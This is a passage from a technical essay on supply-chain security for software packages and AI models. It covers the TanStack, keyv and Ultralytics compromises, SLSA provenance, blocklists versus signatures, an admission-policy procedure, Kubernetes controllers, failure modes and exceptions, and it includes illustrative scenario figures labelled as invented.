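Kurmi and Snyk both described the malicious TanStack packages as having valid SLSA level 3 attestations, which made it seem that the attack had defeated SLSA's strongest build protections. SLSA's maintainers reply that the build platform didn't meet level 3, and that the isolation between builds required at that level would have stopped the attack.

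They are right about TanStack, and the same isolation should have stopped the first two malicious Ultralytics releases. But most npm users could not have known this from a notice that a package had valid provenance. They would have had to find out which platform built the package and how well that platform isolates its builds. SLSA also acknowledges that if an attacker's code gets into a trusted build, no rule about the attestation can undo the damage, because the attestation will be accurate.

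SLSA addresses attacks like the one on keyv with source attestations. If users required proof that two people had approved each change, an attacker would need more than one stolen account. But many small packages have only one maintainer, so the requirement would exclude a lot of useful software.

Larger projects could also require approval for each release. TanStack found that after it set up trusted publishing, any code running in the workflow could publish without a maintainer's approval. If npm had waited for a maintainer to confirm the 84 versions, the maintainer would probably have noticed that nobody on the team had meant to release them.

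Provenance does protect users who check it from simpler attacks by impostors and by thieves who have only a publishing token. The Ultralytics and TanStack attackers had to get into the build itself to pass that check.

The records also help investigators after an attack. When PyPI's staff investigated Ultralytics, the attestations and Sigstore's log showed that the first malicious releases had come through the project's workflow. The staff could therefore rule out a stolen PyPI token for those releases, which left only the source code and the build to examine. *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, written by Martin-Jones for Google's open-source security team, says that responders could audit the attack while it was still going on.

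TanStack's attestations included the workflow run number, so an investigator could go straight to that run's logs and see the failed tests. By about 21:00 the maintainers had searched all 295 of their packages and identified the affected ones. They found the poisoned cache by 21:30, just over two hours after the first malicious release.

### Trusting the publisher, the release and its behaviour

The argument from a valid signature treats three separate decisions as one. A user needs different evidence for each:

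| Decision | Useful evidence | A case in which it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this publisher trustworthy? | Its history, its reputation and who runs it | An attacker publishes under their own name |
| Did the publisher mean to release this version? | A reviewed change, a successful workflow run or an announcement from the publisher | keyv 6.0.0 |
| Does this version behave acceptably? | Reading or scanning the code, running it in isolation, testing the model | Northfield signs a model with a backdoor |

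A signature helps with the first decision by showing which publisher to investigate. The other two decisions concern a particular version, so the user has to make them again for every update. A company that has used keyv for five years has good evidence about its maintainer and the old versions, but almost none about a version released ten minutes ago. This is one reason to wait before installing a new release, even from a publisher with an excellent record.

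Finding malware in a package doesn't always mean that its publisher is untrustworthy. TanStack's maintainers didn't intend to release the 84 malicious versions, and they responded quickly and published a frank account of their mistakes. Rejecting those versions makes sense, but refusing to use anything from TanStack again would be hard to justify.

### How much to reject after an attack

Once users know that a publisher's identity has signed malware, they have to decide what else to reject. They can reject individual digests, ranges of versions, everything from a certain period, or everything the signer has ever released. For TanStack, the choices would look like this:

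| What to reject | Possible rule for TanStack | What it could miss | What it could block unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digests | The 84 malicious packages | A malicious package that nobody has found | Almost nothing |
| Version ranges | react-router from 1.169.5 up to, but not including, 1.169.9, and a similar range for each other package | Malicious versions outside the ranges | Clean versions inside the ranges |
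| A period of time | Everything the release workflow published from 11:29 to 21:30 UTC on May 11 | Malicious releases outside that period | Clean releases within it |
| The whole signer | Everything the release workflow has ever published | Malware under other identities, such as Mistral's | All the clean versions from before and after the attack |

Digests work well for detecting malware that doesn't change. Kurmi found the same malicious file in all the infected TanStack packages, so a scanner could have recognised them all by that file's digest. But in the August campaign that began with keyv, CSA Singapore listed two different digests for the installation script alone. A user who had only one would have missed packages that contained the other.

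Version ranges are convenient but often too wide. OSV lists Ultralytics versions 8.3.41 through 8.3.46 as affected, including 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, but PyPI names only the other four as malicious. Blocking two old releases will affect few people, but the same kind of error can block a version that a company urgently needs.

The period in the table starts when the attacker's files entered the cache and ends when TanStack cleared its caches. A rule based on this period would reject anything the attacker could have influenced by this route, including packages that nobody had examined yet. While clean replacements were still being prepared, GitHub's advisory similarly recommended using only versions from before 19:00 UTC on May 11. For most of the affected packages, that meant going back to a release from March 15.

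The keyv attack shows both the benefit and the drawback of such a rule. The first malicious version appeared at 09:35 UTC, and early lists of affected packages left out ecto, which the attackers didn't infect until 10:28. A rule that rejected everything new from the same maintainer would have blocked ecto before anyone had examined it. But if the rule began with the first malicious change to the repository, shortly after 09:00, it would also have blocked several clean packages released between 09:30 and 09:32. Blocking those for a few hours seems a minor inconvenience, because their users could stay on the previous versions.

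Rejecting everything from a signer blocks many more harmless packages. Of TanStack's 295 packages, 253 (86%) had no malicious versions, including the popular Query, Table and Form families. The number blocked depends on how the user defines the signer. A rule against the TanStack/router release workflow would not affect packages from TanStack's other repositories, while a rule against every package whose name begins with @tanstack would block all 295.

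Only version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package was malicious, but PyPI quarantined the entire project, so users couldn't install the clean 2.4.5 either. GitLab's entry of May 18, six days after the attack, still described the project as quarantined.

Sometimes a publisher has to stop trusting its own key. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland describes how a malicious version of axios got into the workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications. OpenAI replaced its signing certificates as a precaution against misuse of a long-lived key, and older versions of applications such as ChatGPT Desktop were due to stop working after May 8, 2026.

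For most attacks, a user can first reject everything the affected identity signed during the suspicious period, then allow individual releases again as people examine them. Rejecting everything from that signer, regardless of date, is better if the publisher is dishonest, or if nobody can work out when the attacker gained access and whether they still have it.

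## Combining the checks into one decision

After an attack like the one on TanStack, a company may decide to reject everything that a compromised workflow signed during certain hours. The decision has no effect until the company's software applies it to downloads. The same is true of pins, expected signers, provenance rules and blocklists. An *admission policy* is a set of written rules that turns the results of all these checks into one of three decisions:

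- Allow: ordinary programs may load the artifact.
- Quarantine: the files stay in separate storage until a person has looked into the problem. Anyone who wants to try them before then must use an isolated machine with no passwords and no network connection.
- Block: nobody may load the artifact.

### The procedure

```
decide(artifact, policy):
    copy the files to storage that only the checker can change
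    compute the digest of every file, and a root digest
    problems = empty list

    # Blocklist
    if the list has a confirmed entry for this artifact:
        return BLOCK
    if the list has an unconfirmed entry for it:
        add "reported as malicious" to problems
    if the list is unreachable or older than policy.max_list_age:
        add "no current blocklist" to problems

    # Signature
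    if there is a signature, and it is invalid
            or the files differ from the signed manifest:
        return BLOCK
    if no reviewer has approved this root digest:
        if there is no signature:
            add "unsigned" to problems
        else if the signer is not policy.expected_signer:
            add "unexpected signer" to problems

        # Provenance
        if the policy has provenance rules for this artifact
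                and its attestation is missing or breaks them:
            add "wrong or missing provenance" to problems
        if the release is newer than policy.minimum_age:
            add "too new" to problems

    # Format and scans
    if a file has a forbidden format or contains unapproved code:
        add "unsafe format or code" to problems
    if a scan fails or finds something suspicious:
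        add "scan result" to problems

    if problems is empty:
        return ALLOW
    return QUARANTINE and the list of problems
```

Before the scans, the checker reads the model or package files only as bytes, so a malicious pickle cannot run. A scanner that runs the files should do so on an isolated machine.

OSV's records have no field for certainty, so the company has to decide for itself what counts as a "confirmed" entry. It might count an entry as confirmed if nobody has withdrawn it and it either identifies harmful code that others can examine or comes from two finders who each examined the package.

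For the provenance rules, SLSA recommends that the company list the build platforms it trusts and the highest level it trusts each one to reach. If the company doubts that a platform claiming level 3 isolates builds properly, it can cap that platform at level 2.

Format rules check things that a signature may not cover. CoSAI gives the example of a company that refuses all models in pickle format, whoever signed them.

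A reviewer's approval replaces the signature and provenance checks for one exact set of files, but the blocklist check and the scans still apply. If a reviewer approves a model in March and it appears on the blocklist in October, the procedure blocks it from then on.

### Why a blocklist match outweighs a signature

An attacker who takes over a real project can release malware with the expected signature, as happened with keyv 6.0.0. A valid signature is therefore no reason to doubt a confirmed blocklist entry.

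The Windows system that controls which programs may run already applies rules that deny a file before rules that allow it, according to Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*. Microsoft's *Guidance on Creating WDAC Deny Policies* describes a computer that accepts software signed by Microsoft but has a rule against wmic.exe, a genuine Windows component. The computer blocks wmic.exe despite its signature and still runs Microsoft's other programs.

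Absence from a blocklist can't make up for a missing signature. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unsigned models is malicious and the blocklist includes half of the malicious ones. The chance that an unsigned model is malicious falls only to about 1 in 2,000 if it isn't on the list. If an attacker altered a copy for one company, nobody else has seen that file, so its absence from a list of digests is almost no evidence that it is safe.

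Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker allow and deny actions on rules* similarly advises most organisations against relying on a blocklist alone. By default, AppLocker, another Windows tool, blocks any file that no rule mentions.

The table shows what the procedure does with each combination of results, for an artifact that no reviewer has approved:

| Signature | Confirmed match on the blocklist | No match | List stale or unreachable |
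|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, expected signer | Block: an attacker may have used the real publisher's account | Go on to the other checks, and allow if it passes them all | Quarantine: a newer list might include it |
| Valid, other signer | Block: the signer's identity doesn't make malware safe | Quarantine: this could be an impostor or the publisher's new account | Quarantine: somebody must check the signer and update the list |
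| None | Block: the entry is enough | Quarantine: nothing shows who released it | Quarantine: there is no evidence from either check |
| Invalid | Block: there are two reasons to reject it | Block: somebody altered or damaged the files or the signature | Block: a newer list couldn't repair the signature |

Only one of the 12 combinations can lead to "allow". Checking the signature before the blocklist would give the same decisions, but it could change the reason the checker records. "Known malware" is more useful to a security team than "invalid signature", because the team then knows to search for other copies.

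An attacker who has altered a signed model can delete the signature file, which changes the result from "block" to "quarantine". The reviewer therefore needs to know whether the publisher normally signs its models. IBM, for example, publishes the identity that users should expect on its signed Granite models. If one of these models arrives without a signature, the reviewer should assume somebody has tampered with it until a fresh copy shows otherwise.

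### Six artifacts

Suppose a company that uses Northfield's chat model Heron applies this procedure to six artifacts, with a minimum age of seven days:

| Artifact | What the checks find | Decision | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of Heron from a mirror, with an altered chat template | Northfield's signature, but the template doesn't match the manifest | Block | Yes |
| Wren, a harmless model from a volunteer who doesn't sign | No signature and no blocklist entry | Quarantine | The model is harmless, so the delay was unnecessary |
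| widgets 2.6, released by a thief through Alice's account | Alice's signature and a confirmed entry | Block | Yes |
| heron-tools 3.1, a Northfield package with malware in its source code | Northfield's signature, correct provenance, no entry and a clean scan | Allow | No, it is malicious |
| lanternfish 5.0, a popular package in which an analyst mistook a test file for malware | The expected signature and a confirmed entry | Block | No, it is harmless |
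| A quantized copy of Heron from an honest volunteer | The volunteer's signature and no entry | Quarantine | The copy is harmless, so the delay was unnecessary |

The procedure gets heron-tools and lanternfish wrong. The heron-tools mistake is worse, because the malware now runs inside the company. The heron-tools release is eight days old, so it has passed the minimum age, but nobody has noticed the malware yet. Its check results are identical to those of an ordinary Northfield release.

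The company can't correct the mistake about lanternfish by giving signatures more weight. Both lanternfish 5.0 and widgets 2.6 have the expected signature and a confirmed blocklist entry, so a rule that let the signature override the entry would also admit the malicious widgets. Somebody has to read the entry and open the test file.

The two models in quarantine need different work. For Wren, a reviewer can confirm that the repository contains no code, test the model on an isolated machine, and then approve its root digest. These checks don't rule out a backdoor in the weights. For the quantized copy, the company can quantize Northfield's signed weights itself instead of trusting the volunteer.

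### How much each check removes

Suppose 100 malicious artifacts reach a company in a year. The numbers below are invented and show how many would remain after each check if the checks ran in order. An artifact counts as removed if the procedure blocks or quarantines it.

| Kind of attack | At the start | After the blocklist | After the signature | After provenance | After format rules and scans |
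|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor's package or model | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered copy of a real release | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release from the wrong branch of the right repository | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Official release with malware in its source or build | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Official model with a backdoor in its weights | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 22 | 15 | 11 |

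The blocklist removes 43 artifacts, and the signature check then removes another 35. If the signature check ran first, it would remove 70 and the blocklist would remove 8. The same 22 would remain either way. A claim that a check "stopped 43 attacks" therefore means little without knowing which checks had already run.

Two checks add less protection than their separate results suggest if they miss the same attacks. On its own, the signature check would miss 30 of the 100 artifacts: the releases from the wrong branch and everything in the last two kinds of attack. The provenance check alone would miss 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, the share that both missed would be

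0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

or 6 artifacts. In fact both miss 20, because everything that the provenance check misses also has the right signature. The correct calculation uses the provenance check's miss rate among the 30 artifacts that the signature check has already missed:

0.30 × (20 / 30) = 0.20

A hijacked official release passes both checks because both look at where it came from. Here, scanning the contents removes four more. A second scanner with the same list of dangerous functions might remove none of the remaining six, but one that runs each artifact in isolation might catch some.

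### Controllers for container clusters

Many companies run their models in containers on a *cluster*, a group of machines managed as one system. Kubernetes, a common program for managing clusters, starts containers in units called *pods*. Before Kubernetes creates a pod, an *admission controller* can accept or reject the request.

Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes a controller that checks signatures and attestations on container images. An image that matches several policies must satisfy all of them. By default, the controller rejects an image that matches none.

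Some of the controller's settings are easy to misunderstand. If one policy names two signers, a signature from either is enough, and requiring both takes an additional rule. If a policy requires an attestation but has no rule about its contents, the controller checks only that a trusted signer made one. A team could therefore think it was enforcing provenance while accepting a build from any repository. The controller also ignores any *namespace* (a named section of the cluster) whose administrators haven't switched it on.

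Models often sit outside the container image, in storage that the pod opens when it starts. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the model validation operator, a separate tool for checking these models. An administrator records the model's location and expected signer. When someone creates a pod with a certain label, the tool adds a container that runs first and checks the model's OMS signature. If the check fails, the pod doesn't start.

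The tool was an early version when Sigstore announced it, and Red Hat now supplies a copy to its customers. Its main weakness is that a pod starts without a check if a developer forgets the label, and adding the label later has no effect until somebody recreates the pod. A second rule could close this gap by refusing pods that use a model but lack the label. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a 2026 DevConf.CZ talk, combined the tool with Kyverno, a general policy controller, to block pods that refer to unsigned models.

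A cluster controller doesn't protect an engineer who downloads a model to a laptop. To cover laptops and build servers too, a company can run the procedure on its own download server and prevent its machines from reaching the public registries directly.

### Failing open or closed

Sometimes a check can't run because, for example, the blocklist server is down or a scanner crashes. A system *fails open* if it then lets the artifact through, and *fails closed* if it blocks the artifact. The procedure above fails closed, because it quarantines any artifact with a missing result.

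Failing open keeps work going during an outage, but an attacker who can interrupt the connection to the blocklist can disable that check. Failing closed prevents this, but every outage of the checking system stops people from using new artifacts.

Tools have different defaults for when a check fails to run. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, Kubernetes refuses a request by default if the outside service fails to check it. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that Gatekeeper, a policy tool for Kubernetes, changes this default to let the request through and relies on a later audit to find anything that broke the rules.

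Failing closed is risky for Gatekeeper because it runs inside the cluster it protects. If every machine in the cluster disappears, Gatekeeper goes down too. Kubernetes then can't add a machine without Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper can't run until there is a machine. An administrator can break this deadlock by deleting the setting that makes Kubernetes require Gatekeeper's approval. Changes to such settings never need approval from services like Gatekeeper, so the deletion works even during the outage.

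A sensible compromise is to fail closed for new artifacts and keep using those already admitted. If the blocklist is unreachable, a new model stays in quarantine, but a server that restarts can still load last week's model if its digests match the record. The service stays up, and the only added risk is missing blocklist entries published during the outage. A company that updates its list every hour might set the list's maximum age to three hours, so that one or two missed updates don't interrupt work.

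### Who may override a decision

Every policy will sometimes be wrong, so it needs a way to make exceptions. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains how to do this in Binary Authorization, the company's service for checking container images. A developer adds a label to the pod, and Binary Authorization then lets the pod start even if the policy forbids the image. The service always records this in an audit log, which can trigger an alert. This lets engineers act quickly in an emergency, but the safeguard works only if somebody reads the alerts.

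The cloud software company Mirantis offers a much broader override. Its *Container images signing and validation* tells customers to switch from enforcement to warnings if the policy has blocked their pods. This gets the blocked pods running but also lets in every other image with a bad signature until somebody switches enforcement back on.

An exception should apply to one artifact, identified by its digest, and should expire. Exempting a blocklist entry's identifier is riskier, because one identifier can cover several attacks, as it did with LiteLLM.

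How much approval an exception needs should depend on which check failed. If an urgent security fix is blocked only because it is too new, a reviewer on the team could release it. A confirmed blocklist match should get a second opinion from the security team, and the engineer who wants the package shouldn't approve the exception. A file with an invalid signature should hardly ever get an exception, because the user can download a good copy instead.

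### Loading the bytes that were checked

A correct decision only helps if the program then loads the file that was checked. Kubernetes (2023) describes a common arrangement in which a controller checks an image's signature before any machine downloads the image. If the pod refers to the image by a tag, somebody could move the tag to a different image between the check and the download. Sigstore's controller and Kyverno prevent this by looking up the tag's digest and changing the pod's settings to use it.

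The same problem arises when an engineer checks a model and then loads it by its Hugging Face name, because the loading library may download a newer version. It is safer to download the files once, check that copy, and load it from the local folder with downloads switched off.

Shared storage creates another gap. The model validation operator checks the files in one container, and the program in the next container reads them. If another program can write to the same storage, it can change the model after the check and before the read. To prevent this, the company can make the storage read-only or copy the model to a place that only the checker can change.

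The digests must also cover everything the program loads. Fogel and colleagues point out that some designs allow a model's large memory tables to be distributed separately from its other weights. An attacker could then replace the tables without changing the main weights file.

### Rechecking what has already been admitted

The company will eventually learn that it admitted something malicious, as it did with heron-tools 3.1. To find every copy, it needs to record each admitted artifact's name, version, file digests and root digest, and the machines that received it. For a model, it should also record the base model's digest.

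Whenever the blocklist changes, software can compare the new entries with these records. It should check for matching names and versions as well as matching digests, because many entries for packages don't include digests.

Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* describes a service that does something similar for container images. Binary Authorization checks an image only when somebody deploys it, so a later policy change doesn't affect pods already running. Continuous validation reviews running pods, including those started with an emergency override, at least once every 24 hours and records any that break the current rules. It keeps recording a violation until the pod stops, but it doesn't stop the pod.

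Having a person decide whether to shut down running copies of a listed artifact keeps a false report about FastAPI from shutting down a bank's payment system. But if nobody reads the log, the malware keeps running. SLSA warns that finding a bad artifact does little good unless somebody acts on it. A company could automatically block new machines from loading a newly listed artifact, alert the people responsible for the running copies, and shut those copies down only after a person has confirmed that the listing is correct.

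The company should log every decision, with the digests, the signer, the versions of the policy and blocklist, the reasons, and the name of anyone who made an exception. Google Cloud records why Binary Authorization blocked an image. Records of allowed artifacts matter at least as much as records of blocked ones, because investigators need to know after an attack which artifacts got in and which checks they passed.

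### A promotion gate for language models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a 2026 position paper from the University of Glasgow, proposes a *promotion gate* that combines several of these checks for models, datasets and packages. An artifact must pass the gate before a team can use it in training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate enforces rules on file formats, verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans the files. It can also use results from tools that watch programs as they run, if the company has them. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records why.

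The gate's decision is based partly on signed *release claims* from the publisher. These include the file formats, whether the artifact contains custom code, the results of earlier scans, and the permissions the artifact needs, such as network or GPU access. The company can use the list of permissions to restrict the model after admitting it. For instance, if the claims don't list internet access as a need, the company can block it, which would limit what hidden malware could steal.

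In the paper's main example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and requests a safer format or a signature. If a test on an isolated machine then shows the model starting unexpected programs or connecting to the internet, the gate blocks it.

The proposal doesn't assume that most artifacts have trustworthy provenance, which makes it more realistic for today's hubs. But it has no separate step for checking a blocklist, so the gate could miss a package that others have already blocklisted.

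The researchers haven't published results yet. They plan to test the gate on a package attack, known malicious models and models with backdoors. One measure is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on this measure, so the result will mean little without the other planned measures, which include false alarms on harmless artifacts and the delay the gate causes.

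### Relying on someone else's verification

A large program may have hundreds of dependencies, each with several attestations, and few companies can check them all. SLSA therefore defines a *verification summary attestation*, a signed statement in which one organisation reports that it has checked an artifact against a policy. The statement includes the artifact's digest, the verifier, the time, the policy, the result and the SLSA level. A user who trusts the verifier can check this one statement instead of all the original evidence.

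The summary can also count the dependencies at each level. In SLSA's example, a package at Build level 3, the highest level, has 13 dependencies: five at level 3, seven at level 2 and one at level 1. A company that requires at least level 2 for a package and all its dependencies would reject this one because of the single dependency at level 1.

Summaries can also protect trade secrets. Oracle's Macaron tool issues them. Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* explains that the team behind its Graal Development Kit wants to keep its build details confidential. Users receive a statement that somebody verified the provenance, but not the provenance itself. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* adds that a company can save these statements to avoid repeating a resource-intensive check.

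A company that relies on a verifier's signed summary has to trust the verifier's judgement and its signing key, and should accept only particular combinations of signer and verifier. The summary can also go out of date. A verifier that checked only the provenance of the malicious TanStack packages would have passed them, and its summary would have stayed valid after the malware became known. The company should therefore also check its own current blocklist.

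### The objection that most models are unsigned

A policy that quarantines every unsigned model will hold up nearly everything on Hugging Face, because few authors there sign their models. Engineers who can't get their work done under the policy will probably find ways around it, such as downloading models at home.

Suppose a research team wants to try 40 new models a week and only one has a signature from an expected signer. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each of the other 39 will need nearly 10 hours a week, and may soon start approving models without checking them.

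The objection is strong against a rule that requires a signature for every use, but weaker against a policy that lets researchers work with models in quarantine. The team could automatically send any model with safetensors weights and no custom code to an isolated machine, where researchers could test it straight away. If 30 of the 39 models qualified, the reviewer would need to examine only the other nine before anyone tried them, which would take just over two hours. Most of the 30 would never need a full review, because the team would try them once and delete them.

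A model needs closer examination before it handles customers' data or controls other software. By then the team has usually narrowed its choice to one or two models, so it can spend a day on each. If the publisher doesn't sign its files, the team can review and test them and then pin their digests.

Requiring signatures from all community authors would also have limited value, because a signature from an unknown account gives no reason to trust its first release. The rule is more useful for publishers that already sign, such as NVIDIA and IBM, since a missing signature then suggests something is wrong.

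A company can introduce such a policy gradually. Sigstore's controller can warn about images that match no policy instead of rejecting them, and Google Cloud offers a trial mode that lets every image run but records those that would fail. A few weeks of warnings would show how many harmless artifacts the rules would stop and which publishers need an exception. The company should set a date for switching to enforcement, because the policy won't block anything until then.
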